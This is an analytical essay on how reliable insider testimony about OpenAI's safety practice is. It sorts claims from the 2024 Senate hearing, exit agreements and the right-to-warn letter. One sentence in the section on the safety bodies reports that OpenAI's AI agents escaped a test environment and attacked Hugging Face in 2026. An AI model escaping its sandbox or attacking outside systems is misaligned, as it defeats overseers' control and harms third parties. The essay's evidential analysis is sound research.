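# Former OpenAI employees' public testimony as evidence on the company's safety and security practice

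## OpenAI, its safety bodies and the insiders who testified

OpenAI is the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded it in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. Since late 2023, several people who have worked there or served on its board have publicly claimed that the company rushed its model testing, protected its models poorly, gave its safety researchers too few resources or misled its own directors. OpenAI has disputed much of this, and other insiders have defended the company.

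All of them are insiders, meaning current or former employees or directors who had access to information that the company does not publish. "Testimony" here means any public statement that an insider offers as fact, from a social media post to an answer in federal court. "Sworn testimony" means only statements made under oath. Altman is also an insider, so his denials are testimony and need the same checking as the accusations.

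### A nonprofit board over a for-profit company

In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary to pay for larger research and products, and the nonprofit kept control of it, as OpenAI explains in *Our structure*. Investors could earn only a capped return. The nonprofit wholly owned a company that controlled the for-profit, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, so a single board had ultimate control. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the company's later restructuring, quotes a clause in the for-profit's operating agreement that gave the duty to the mission "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". On paper, then, OpenAI's directors did not have to weigh worries about an unsafe product against shareholders' money, as directors of an ordinary company do.

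The board had six members in November 2023. According to *Non-profit motives*, a press article from that month, three were co-founders (Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist) and three were independent: Adam D'Angelo, co-founder of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. A majority could add or remove directors, and the board answered to no one else. A majority required four votes, so the independents could not act without at least one co-founder. On 17 November Sutskever sided with them, and the board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been candid with it. Staff and Microsoft, the lead investor, then pressed the board to rehire him, as GZERO Media recounts in *OpenAI announces next model and new safety committee*, and he returned within days. Toner and McCauley left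 the board, while D'Angelo stayed and still serves on it.

OpenAI's legal structure changed in October 2025, when the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI Group and appoints its directors.

### The safety bodies and the rules

The Deployment Safety Board was a joint Microsoft and OpenAI body that reviewed models before release. Microsoft (2023) described it in a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit. The two companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a review before its first release or before its use in further products. Staff documented for the board how they had identified, measured and managed the model's risks, including the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The companies set up the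 process in 2021 and used it for several models, including GPT-4. Microsoft then ran a second review of its own on the finished product. The paper is one partner's account, written for a government audience, of how the process was meant to run. It does not establish that every launch went through the process, and a former director has made a specific allegation on that point.

The Superalignment team researched a much longer-term problem. Alignment means getting an AI system to act on human intentions, and the usual methods rely on people being able to tell whether the system has done well. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), dated 5 July, Sutskever and Jan Leike, then Head of Alignment, argued that those methods would fail for systems much smarter than their supervisors. They gave themselves four years to find better ones. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher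 of roughly human ability and use large amounts of computing power to multiply its work. They would check the methods partly by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether their tests detected them. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, but half a dozen unnamed people told Fortune (2024) that it never came close to keeping that promise. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, when both its leaders left.

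According to the announcement, the Superalignment team's work was in addition to OpenAI's existing efforts to make current products such as ChatGPT safe, which other staff handled. A witness from the team therefore saw closely how the company treated long-term research, but not necessarily how it tested a product in the week before launch.

OpenAI (2023) adopted the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a set of published rules, on 18 December 2023, a month after the fight over Altman. This version was labelled "beta". Staff were to score each model, before and after safeguards, as low, medium, high or critical for four kinds of danger: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and autonomy, meaning a model's capacity to act, spread or do AI research with little human help.

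OpenAI could release a model only if its score after safeguards was medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if that score was high or lower. For biological and chemical threats, a "high" score meant, among other things, that the model gave real help in creating a weapon to anyone with basic training, such as an introductory university course. A high or critical score before safeguards also required the company to tighten security to prevent theft of the model. A Preparedness team tested the models and reported to a Safety Advisory Group of staff from across the company. Executives made the decisions and the board could reverse them, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (The Star, 2023).

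OpenAI's board formed a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. In September it became an independent oversight body under Zico Kolter, with the power to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed, The Decoder reported. In April 2025 OpenAI cut the framework's four levels to two, High and Critical. Under the revised rules, models at the High level need adequate safeguards before release, and those at the Critical level also need them during development.

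More changes came in August 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework. The same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved the Preparedness team. A spokesperson told ETV Bharat, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI still names both oversight groups but describes their roles loosely, writing that its safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee.

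### Eight witnesses

Eight people account for most of the testimony that outsiders argue over.

| Witness | Role at OpenAI | Service | What the role put within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Toner | Independent director | 2021 to November 2023 | What executives told the board; the directors' deliberations over Altman |
| Tasha McCauley | Independent director | 2018 to November 2023 | The same, over a longer period |
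| William Saunders | Alignment researcher | Three years, to February 2024 | Alignment research; systems and internal discussion open to technical staff |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher | 2022 to April 2024 | Forecasts and internal discussion of how the company would handle AGI |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Superalignment researcher | 2023 to April 2024 | The Superalignment team's work during most of its existence |
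| Jan Leike | Head of Alignment, co-leader of Superalignment | 2021 to May 2024 | Dealings with management over staff and computing power |
| Rosie Campbell | Policy researcher | 2021 to late 2024 | Policy work and planning for more capable systems |
| David Robinson | Head of transparency work on the safety team | About three and a half years, to autumn 2026 | The drafting of the Preparedness Framework; safety reports at launch |

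Saunders, Kokotajlo, Leike, Campbell and Robinson resigned. OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He disputed the allegation and said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

Each witness's dates of service limit what they can say about OpenAI's safety bodies. Toner and McCauley left the board before the Preparedness Framework existed. Saunders overlapped with it for about two months, Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner for about four, Leike for five and Campbell for less than a year. Robinson said that he had helped to draft the framework and had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models (the most capable of their time), as Reuters reported in CNA's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. Bloomberg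 also reported, in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), that he led transparency work on the safety team. Of the eight, only he could have seen how the company applied the framework through 2025 and 2026, so the evidence for that period depends heavily on him. Several of the witnesses were at OpenAI during the events of 2023, though in different parts of the company.

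Other insiders include Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, and Sutskever, who both gave evidence in Musk's lawsuit against the company. Several employees have spoken anonymously, so readers cannot check what they were in a position to see.

### When they spoke, and under what conditions

The best-known statements were made on or around six occasions. In the table, "questioned" means that someone with an official duty or an opposing interest could ask the witness follow-up questions on the spot.

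| Date | Occasion | Insiders who spoke | Sworn or questioned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 November 2023 | The board dismisses Altman | The board, in a short public statement | Neither |
| 4 June 2024 | Open letter, *A Right to Warn* | 11 current or former OpenAI employees, six of them anonymous | Neither |
| 17 September 2024 | Senate subcommittee hearing | Toner, Saunders | Questioned; no oath on the hearing page |
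| 18 June 2025 | *The OpenAI Files* | Dozens of former employees, through a compilation | Neither |
| Spring 2026 | *Musk v. Altman* trial | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and others | Sworn and questioned |
| October 2026 | Three dismissals and a resignation | The three researchers; Robinson | Neither |

Thirteen people signed the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Kokotajlo and Saunders signed by name. Two signatories came from Google DeepMind and, according to the letter's own list, had never worked at OpenAI. The signatories mostly asked for protections for people who want to speak out, and gave few facts about particular events at OpenAI.

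Toner and Saunders were two of four witnesses at the hearing, where senators could question them. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) page has the witness list and written statements but contains no mention of an oath, so it doesn't support calling the testimony "sworn". The lack of a confirmed oath matters less than it might seem, because a knowingly false statement to a congressional inquiry can be a federal crime with or without one. A bigger weakness is that nobody from OpenAI was there to cross-examine the witnesses. Senators had only a few minutes each and did not have the company's files.

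*The OpenAI Files* is a dossier compiled from more than 200 sources by two watchdog groups critical of the company, the Tech Oversight Project and the Midas Project. The Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025) presents it as an investigation and calls on lawmakers to act. Nobody swore to the compilation itself or answered questions about it, so a statement copied into it has the same evidential weight as it had in its original source.

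Only the trial combined an oath with hostile questioning. Musk had sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft in federal court in Oakland, accusing them of betraying the nonprofit mission. Musk's lawyers used the testimony of Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, and Altman testified that he believed himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". The company's side therefore faced the same test as its critics. But the dispute was about charity and control, so lawyers had reason to raise safety practice only where it helped their arguments on those issues.

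On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, at least two of whom worked on safety and alignment. It said they had mishandled sensitive information, according to an AFP report in The Standard, *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. The three dispute that account. On 3 October The Atlantic published Robinson's essay on why he had quit. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". Neither the essay nor the reply was under oath, and no one has cross-examined either side on these statements.

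Some well-known statements were made outside the six occasions. Leike explained his resignation in a series of posts on X in May 2024, Aschenbrenner told his story in a podcast interview the following month, and Campbell published her farewell message to colleagues. A podcast host can press a guest, but has no documents to confront him with and cannot compel him to answer.

Very little of this material comes from a setting designed to catch false statements, and most of it comes from people who had left OpenAI, some on bad terms. Many of them also had inside knowledge of the company that no regulator or journalist had at the time. What can an outsider reasonably conclude from their statements about how OpenAI handled safety and security in practice?

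## Sorting what a witness saw, heard, judged and predicted

Insiders rarely testify only about what they saw at work. In a single paragraph, a witness may describe an event, repeat a news story, judge the company and predict what it will do. A reader who accepts or rejects the whole paragraph will probably get part of it wrong. Readers can assess testimony more accurately by separating it into individual claims and asking what the witness bases each one on.

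Almost everything that insiders have said about OpenAI can be sorted into four categories. A first-hand observation is something the witness saw, did or read on the job. Hearsay is something the witness learned from other people or from press reports (courts use the word more narrowly). A judgement is an assessment that people who agree on the facts could still dispute, such as whether a company tested a model enough. A forecast is a claim about something that had not happened when the witness spoke.

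Each kind of statement needs a different check. Readers can check an observation against records or the account of a colleague who saw the same thing. For hearsay, they can go back to the original source, which may be public and better than the witness's version. For a judgement, they can check the facts the witness had in mind. They can't check a forecast until its date arrives, and even if it comes true, it may prove little about how the company behaved.

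Sorting claims this way does not rank them by truth, since some hearsay is easy to confirm and outsiders cannot check some firsthand observations.

### The hearing of 17 September 2024

The Senate hearing is good practice material because the written statements, the transcript and some of the documents behind the claims are public. Helen Toner and William Saunders spoke about OpenAI. The other two witnesses, Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, and David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta, spoke mainly about the rest of the industry.

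The witnesses gave their oral testimony under oath, although the committee's hearing page does not mention it. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) records Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the session, asking them to rise and swearing them in.

The spoken testimony differs slightly from the written version. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders (2024) wrote that "hundreds of other engineers" could have stolen OpenAI's models, but when he testified he said "employees", a wider group. He also wrote that the company had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor", but said "speed of deployment" instead of "deployment" when he spoke. The oath covered the testimony the witnesses were "about to give", so where the two versions differ, the spoken one is safer to quote as sworn. The transcript is lightly edited and has some obvious errors, so no conclusion should depend on a single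 word.

The table sorts ten claims from the hearing, some of which needed two labels.

| Witness | Claim | Kind | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders | For long periods, he or hundreds of others could have bypassed access controls and stolen models, including GPT-4 | First-hand observation; "hundreds" may be an inference | Permission records, security reports or audits from his years there; a colleague who knew of the same flaws |
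| Saunders | OpenAI repeatedly put speed of deployment before rigor | Judgement | Dated cases of a launch that went ahead with planned tests unfinished |
| Saunders | OpenAI often set release dates first and decided the amount of safety work afterwards | Observation or hearsay; he did not say which | Launch calendars; dates promised to customers |
| Saunders | The Superalignment team's leaders and many key researchers resigned after struggling for resources | Observation of the struggle until February 2024; hearsay after that | The leaders' own accounts; requests for computing power and the replies |
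| Saunders | OpenAI's new o1 model could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat | Hearsay | OpenAI's safety report on o1 |
| Saunders | OpenAI's new system went from failing to qualify for a computing contest to winning gold | Hearsay | OpenAI's launch post; contest results |
| Saunders | AGI is plausible in as little as three years | Forecast | Events up to September 2027, and then only in part |
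| Toner | Her time on the board taught her how fragile internal guardrails are when money is at stake | Judgement, resting on observations she mostly did not describe | Board minutes; the other directors |
| Toner | Microsoft launched GPT-4 in India without the Deployment Safety Board's approval | An event from her time as a director, which she told from press reports | The safety board's approval records; Microsoft |
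| Toner | OpenAI staff said the company could not fully carry out its safety commitments before the GPT-4o launch | Hearsay | The staff themselves; test schedules |

### What Saunders was in a position to know

Saunders's claim about access controls is the most specific thing he said about OpenAI's conduct, and it belongs in the strongest category because a member of technical staff can know what his own account lets him reach. But he gave no dates, named no internal system, did not explain the flaws, and did not say that he or anyone else had tried to use them. The period he described can be limited only to his years at the company, which the Center for Humane Technology's *Former OpenAI Engineer William Saunders on Silence, Safety* gives as 2021 to 2024. His mention of GPT-4 narrows this a little, since that model existed only in the later part of his service. He might have taken the figure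 of "hundreds" from a list of people with the same permissions, or he might have estimated it. Checking the claim would require records and colleagues' accounts from outside the hearing.

The claim that OpenAI "repeatedly prioritized speed of deployment over rigor" sounds just as factual but is harder to check, because "repeatedly" implies particular cases and he named none. In the same sentence he credited OpenAI with having "pioneered aspects of this testing". He came closer to facts when Blumenthal asked whether employees' rewards favoured safety or speed. He replied that OpenAI had a goal it called "maintaining research velocity" and was reluctant to adopt more secure systems that would slow researchers down. He also said that it often first promised customers a release date and then decided how much safety work to do, subject to office politics.

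These answers are more useful than the prepared sentence because they describe a mechanism that documents could confirm. But Saunders worked on alignment research, not launch testing, so he may have learned about release dates from colleagues, and nobody asked him whether he had.

OpenAI had already given the senators the opposite judgement. On 31 July 2024 its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote in reply to questions from five senators that the company was "dedicated to implementing rigorous safety protocols at every stage", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reported that he also assured them employees had ways to raise concerns. A reader could check whether employees had a channel for complaints, but "rigorous" is a judgement, like Saunders's, and Kwon had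 an interest in defending the company.

The o1 system card (OpenAI, 2024), the safety report published at the model's launch on 12 September, describes outside testing. METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, received an early version on 26 August and o1-preview, the version OpenAI was about to release, on 3 September. It tested until 9 September. In the time it had, METR could not confidently put an upper limit on what the models could do. Several dated cases like this one would be needed to support Saunders's judgement. This case alone does not establish "repeatedly", and it happened after he had left. OpenAI published the limitation itself, which counts in its favour.

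Saunders's sentence about the Superalignment team makes two claims that need separating. He belonged to the team until February 2024, and Jan Leike, one of its leaders, managed him for much of his time at OpenAI, so he could have seen it struggle for resources. The leaders resigned in May, three months after he left, and by then he was relying on public statements and whatever former colleagues told him. The word "after" also suggests that the struggle caused the resignations, which he could not have observed. Leike gave his own reasons in a post that Blumenthal read out, saying that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities until they reached "a breaking point". Leike is the source to cite for his motive, but there are better sources on the team's resources than either man's summary.

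Blumenthal then asked whether the witnesses agreed with Leike. Saunders said he did, and began explaining that he thought Leike had meant OpenAI was not ready for models rated high risk under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had not yet rated any model high. Saunders was mostly judging the company's readiness for future models, in support of a manager he respected, so counting his answer as a second witness confirming Leike's account would be a mistake.

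In another answer, Saunders described from firsthand knowledge the non-disparagement agreement that OpenAI gave him when he resigned. He would have needed to see other people's paperwork to know whether every departing employee received one.

### Two claims checked against OpenAI's own documents

Two of Saunders's sentences are about o1, which OpenAI announced five days before the hearing and seven months after he left. He could not have observed what they describe while working at the company. Readers can check both claims in OpenAI's publications.

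The first claim is that o1 was the first system to show "steps towards biological weapons risk", because it could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat. This is close to OpenAI's own wording. The company found that o1-preview and o1-mini could help experts with "the operational planning of reproducing a known biological threat", and it rated both models medium for this risk, the highest rating that still allowed release.

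OpenAI based the rating on a good deal of testing. In one test, 44 biologists compared the models' answers to long questions about biological threats with answers written by human experts. They judged o1-preview, without its safeguards, more accurate in 72% of the comparisons. In another, six biologists used it for a week, and all six found it significantly more useful than the internet alone. The models mostly failed when OpenAI tested them on practical laboratory tasks done on a computer, such as ordering DNA.

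Saunders left out the next part of OpenAI's summary, in which the company called the risk limited because experts who could use such help already know a great deal. The company also said that the models did not enable non-experts to create biological threats, since they could not replace hands-on laboratory skill. A listener who heard only Saunders could easily have imagined a greater risk. The core of his sentence is right, and the word "first" is accurate for OpenAI's own models, since the company had rated the earlier GPT-4o low, but the card does not establish it for every developer's. OpenAI tested for this capability, found it and published the result, which weakens his point that a developer without rigorous testing might miss a capability like this.

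The second claim holds up much less well. Saunders told the senators that he had spent years in high school training for a prestigious international computer science competition, and that OpenAI's new system "leaps from failing to qualify to winning a gold medal". The competition appears to be the International Olympiad in Informatics, and OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports the results.

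OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 olympiad under the contestants' conditions: ten hours, six problems and at most 50 submissions per problem. The model generated many possible answers and used a selection method to choose which 50 to submit. It scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. OpenAI estimated that submitting answers at random would have earned 156.

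The gold-medal score came from a separate test in which OpenAI allowed the model 10,000 submissions per problem, 200 times the contest limit. The model scored 362.14, above the gold threshold. So no OpenAI system had won gold under the contest's rules, and the one that passed the threshold was a specialised version of o1, not the model OpenAI had just released to the public.

The post doesn't support "failing to qualify" either. The closest evidence there is a comparison on Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests, where GPT-4o did better than only 11% of human competitors. A model that weak would probably not qualify for an olympiad, but OpenAI did not report any attempt to qualify with an earlier system. If Saunders had another source, he did not name it.

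He misstated a public result under oath, on a subject he knew well, and the error made his warning stronger. Nothing suggests that he did so knowingly, and OpenAI's own phrase, "above the gold medal threshold", is easy to misread. The error has no direct bearing on what he saw of OpenAI's security, but it is a reason for caution about his unsupported quantities, such as "hundreds" and "long periods of time", because the one striking comparison that a reader can fully check was overstated.

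The Decoder's *AGI system could be built in as little as three years* repeated the mistake in its report of the hearing, quoting the gold-medal sentence without mentioning the submission limits. Because the article quotes the testimony, it is not independent evidence for the claim.

### A forecast that falls due in September 2027

Saunders used the contest result to introduce his forecast. He acknowledged that "significant gaps" remained, but said he believed it was plausible that someone could build an AGI system "in as little as three years". He used the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which is highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Three years from the hearing is 17 September 2027.

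The medal was part of Saunders's argument, so the correction weakens that argument as it stood in 2024. His claim became roughly true a year later, when OpenAI's entry reached a gold-medal score in the olympiad's online track, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal level score* (2025). The entry had the same time limit and the same 50 submissions as the human contestants. OpenAI used general-purpose models this time, with no special training for the event.

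The words "plausible" and "as little as" make Saunders's forecast a weak claim, but readers often drop them and remember that he predicted AGI by 2027. At the end of the hearing, Blumenthal invited the witnesses to guess when AI would be as smart as people. Saunders said that when he had thought about it, he had put the chance of something "catastrophically dangerous" arriving in roughly three years at 10% or more, though it would probably take longer. This estimate differs from the prepared sentence because it concerns a dangerous system, which need not be AGI. It is also unclear when his three years began.

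Saunders's 10% forecast is hard to prove wrong. Suppose a sceptic had put the chance at 1%. If such a system arrives by September 2027, Saunders will deserve credit, because he gave that outcome ten times the probability the sceptic did. If none arrives, that outcome was 90% likely on his figure and 99% likely on the sceptic's, a ratio of about 0.91, so it would be only weak evidence against him.

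People may also disagree on whether AGI has arrived. Toner wrote in her statement that the concept is "highly contested", and Mitchell told the senators that she did not know what it would mean for an AI system to have human-level intelligence.

Whether Saunders's estimate proves correct matters less for judging OpenAI's practice than a remark he added, that he thought "a lot of people inside of OpenAI" would talk about similar things. This is a claim about what his colleagues believed, and their messages or public statements could confirm it. Toner, a former board member, said similarly that many people inside the leading laboratories thought they might reach AGI in 10 or 20 years, and that some thought it could take one to three. If staff did expect danger that soon, it is fair to ask why the company's preparations did not match, whether or not the expectation was correct. Saunders gave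 this mismatch as his reason for leaving.

### What Toner knew as a director, and what she read

Toner (2024), in *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, wrote that her time on the board "taught me how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". This line, her best-known about OpenAI, does not appear in her spoken opening, but Blumenthal read it back to her and asked what she had in mind.

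She answered with two examples. The first was Microsoft's launch of GPT-4 in India without the Deployment Safety Board's approval, which happened while she was a director. The second was the launch of GPT-4o in May 2024, six months after she left the board. She said OpenAI released that model the day before a Google event, and that people inside the company had raised concerns about its ability to honour its safety commitments. She presented both examples as publicly reported.

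On GPT-4o, she was relying on press reports, so her account adds no support to them. OpenAI denied taking shortcuts in testing the model. As a director, though, she might have learned of the India case through the board, and her reliance on press reports there doesn't prove that she knew nothing more. She told Senator Josh Hawley that she could speak only as far as her confidentiality obligations allowed, and a witness under that constraint may cite a newspaper for something she knows first-hand. An outsider cannot tell from her answer whether she was doing so, and should not credit her with inside knowledge that she did not claim.

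Hawley asked Toner to elaborate on her claim, made earlier that year, that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes, something only a few people could have observed. She named the Deployment Safety Board as one process she had been thinking of and returned to the India launch. She did not say what Altman had told the directors, when he had said it or how it differed from the truth. Her accusation is a first-hand observation, but it was no more detailed after the hearing than before.

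Some of Toner's other statements are easy to misread as claims about OpenAI. She wrote that "in some companies" launch dates dictate how much safety work happens before release, without naming OpenAI. In the hearing she described safety teams that receive a product a couple of weeks before a launch deadline, and added, "I'm not trying to refer to any specific incidents at OpenAI." Saunders made a similar claim about OpenAI, but citing Toner as a second witness to the practice there would misrepresent her testimony.

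Hawley read her Altman's earlier assurance to the Senate that OpenAI tests its systems extensively before release, brings in outside experts for detailed reviews and independent audits, and builds in safety monitoring. She conceded that OpenAI's activities could accurately be described in those terms, but to her the important questions were how much is enough and who decides. When Hawley asked whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public, she said that it depended "entirely" on how fast its research progressed. She had serious concerns if the company's most aggressive predictions were right, but said they might well be wrong, in which case she was "somewhat less concerned". She also praised the idea behind the Preparedness Framework, but worried about reports that OpenAI had reassigned the expert in charge of it.

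These concessions deserve more weight than most of her criticisms, because a critic gains nothing by making them. They also narrow the dispute. Altman's list of safety measures can be accurate even if the measures are too weak, since words such as "extensive" set no minimum. Toner's criticisms and Altman's claims about testing can therefore both be true. To get further, a reader needs to know what a particular test involved and who could have delayed the launch over it.

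### What the oath and the questions add

An oath makes a deliberate lie riskier. That matters most for first-hand observations, where the witness knows whether the statement is true. Saunders would have been taking a serious risk if he had invented the security flaws, since OpenAI's records might have exposed him. An oath adds much less credibility to judgements and forecasts, which are hard to prove false. It also doesn't prevent honest mistakes about things the witness read, as with the gold medal claim, which was made under oath too.

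The questions helped, though some helped more than others. Without them, the hearing would not have produced the 10% figure, the account of how OpenAI set release dates or the concession about Altman's testimony. Hawley got that concession by reading the other side's words aloud and asking if they were accurate, which was the most adversarial technique anyone used that afternoon.

But the senators were not testing the witnesses. Blumenthal introduced them as "experts of conscience and conviction", and he and Hawley were promoting a legislative framework that Saunders had endorsed in his statement. According to *Blumenthal and Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, the hearing was meant to explore guardrails and hear about experts' "firsthand experience". All five of Saunders's answers were to questions from Blumenthal, who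 did not ask about the access controls. So nobody asked when the flaws existed, which system they affected, how he knew that hundreds of people could use them, or whether OpenAI had fixed them.

Without cross-examination, OpenAI lost a chance to reply and outsiders lost a source of information. An opposing lawyer could have asked Saunders about the 49th-percentile figure in the launch post and seen whether he corrected himself. The lawyer would also have had to decide whether to ask about the security flaws, knowing that the answer might include dates.

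## Who was free to speak: exit agreements, the right-to-warn letter and dismissals

The eight main witnesses are a small share of the people who have worked at OpenAI. Whether this counts against the critics, as some readers think, depends on what former employees risked by speaking. Silence from hundreds of them is some evidence that they had nothing serious to report if they could criticize the company freely, but it is compatible with almost any opinion of the company if criticism could cost them most of their savings.

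### What OpenAI asked departing staff to sign

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that vests, or becomes theirs, over time. In May 2024 the Vox reporter Kelsey Piper revealed that the company's exit paperwork contained a non-disparagement clause, which barred those who signed from criticising the company. According to a passage from her report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the ban lasted for life, and even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a breach. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which Piper thought was likely worth millions of dollars.

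Confidentiality agreements are common in the technology industry, but the threat to equity was unusual, according to IT Brew's *Sam Altman says he's embarrassed OpenAI threatened ex-employees into signing NDAs* (2024). It was also unclear how much of the clause OpenAI could enforce, and a departing employee would have had to risk their equity to find out. The US National Labor Relations Board had severely restricted such terms in severance agreements in 2023, though its decision did not cover supervisors.

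Kokotajlo refused to sign the exit agreement. VentureBeat reported that he wrote on X that he thought its non-disparagement clause unethical and had given up his vested equity so that he could criticise OpenAI. OpenAI later said that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, so he may have lost nothing, but he did not know that when he refused. Because he expected to lose the equity, he had little reason to criticise the company insincerely, though he could still be mistaken.

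Most people gave in, according to a later Vox report quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. When one man held out, OpenAI told him it could bar him from selling his equity. Such a ban is nearly as serious as taking the equity away, because people who own equity in a private company can usually sell it only when the company lets them.

### Signatures, an apology and a partial release

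Altman apologised on X on 18 May 2024, saying it was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" while running the company, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). He also claimed he "did not know this was happening", Gizmodo reported.

Four days later Vox published leaked company documents. Business Insider reported that Altman had signed one of them, an incorporation document for the holding company that handles OpenAI's equity, on 10 April 2023. Several passages in it gave the holding company almost unlimited power to take equity back. Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had told staff that the provision dated from 2019, that his team had noticed it about a month earlier, and that the delay "is on me". But according to a Vox passage quoted by the blogger Hasnain, Kwon had signed a separation letter telling people with vested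 equity that they were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep it.

The signatures are stronger evidence against Kwon than against Altman. Altman could have signed a long incorporation document without studying every clause or knowing how the staff who handled departures used it. Kwon signed the letter that made the demand, which was one plain sentence. A generous reading is that he thought of the release as a routine waiver of legal claims and forgot that it also banned criticism.

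In a message to former employees on 23 May, which CNBC saw and NBC Los Angeles published, OpenAI acknowledged that they might have been told to sign a release with a non-disparagement provision to keep their equity. It said it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. OpenAI said it was "incredibly sorry", dropped the provision from its standard paperwork and promised not to enforce it in agreements already signed.

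Within a week of the former staff's specific accusation, anyone could check it against the company's own documents and admission. The former staff were right about the clause and the threat to equity, but what Altman knew is still unresolved. Their claim was unusually easy to settle because OpenAI had given each departing employee a copy of the evidence. Departing employees don't get copies of security audits, so claims about security are harder to check.

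The release did not apply where the non-disparagement clause was mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) accordingly reports that "a majority" of past employees were released. Two months later Kwon told senators that the company had voided the provisions for all current and former employees, according to a letter to Altman from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan (Office of Senator Warren (2024)). OpenAI may have widened the release in a follow-up message that July, or the two lawmakers may have simplified what Kwon wrote. Outsiders do not know how many people the exception covered or who they were.

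The change also left confidentiality duties in place. A former employee can now say that OpenAI rushed its testing, but risks a legal claim by saying which test it cut short and what the results were. This is one reason so much of the testimony consists of judgements with few details. When a witness such as Saunders gives no dates, a reader cannot tell from that alone whether the cause is a contract, a poor memory, or the lack of any definite event.

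### The people who said nothing

Former OpenAI staff who speak publicly differ from those who stay silent, and this selection effect probably distorts the evidence in both directions. The exit agreements kept some critics quiet, so a count of public complaints made before OpenAI released people from them is too low. But people with strong complaints are also the most willing to accept the consequences of speaking, while those who left reasonably content have little reason to write an essay about it. The critics' average opinion is therefore likely to be harsher than that of all former staff.

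Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, published in the week the exit agreements became public, lists eight people known for their concerns about AI safety who had recently left. Only two of them, Leike and Kokotajlo, had publicly connected their departures with safety. Saunders, one of the other six, had left in February with a non-disparagement agreement. He signed the open letter on 4 June, less than two weeks after OpenAI released former employees from such agreements, and testified in the Senate in September. His opinion of the company had probably changed little since he left, so his earlier silence did not mean he was satisfied.

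After Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023, an investigation concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal". According to Transformer, which cites the Washington Post, employees had no way to share information with the investigators confidentially. The lack of damning accounts from staff is therefore weak evidence in his favour, since anyone giving one would have had to do so under their own name, about a chief executive who was back in his job.

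Support for the company needs the same scrutiny. During the crisis of November 2023, 95% of the staff, far more people than all the critics together, signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate Altman. But they signed in front of their colleagues, their equity depended on the company surviving, and the letter was about who should run OpenAI, not how it tested models. Leike, Kokotajlo, Aschenbrenner and the policy researcher Cullen O'Keefe appear not to have signed, which suggests that at least some of the later critics already disagreed with most of their colleagues.

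### The right-to-warn letter

By the time *A Right to Warn* appeared on 4 June 2024, OpenAI had released most of its former staff from the ban on criticising the company. The current OpenAI employees who signed the letter all did so anonymously.

| Employer | Signed by name | Signed anonymously |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, current staff | 0 | 4 |
| OpenAI, former staff | 5 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind, current staff | 1 | 0 |
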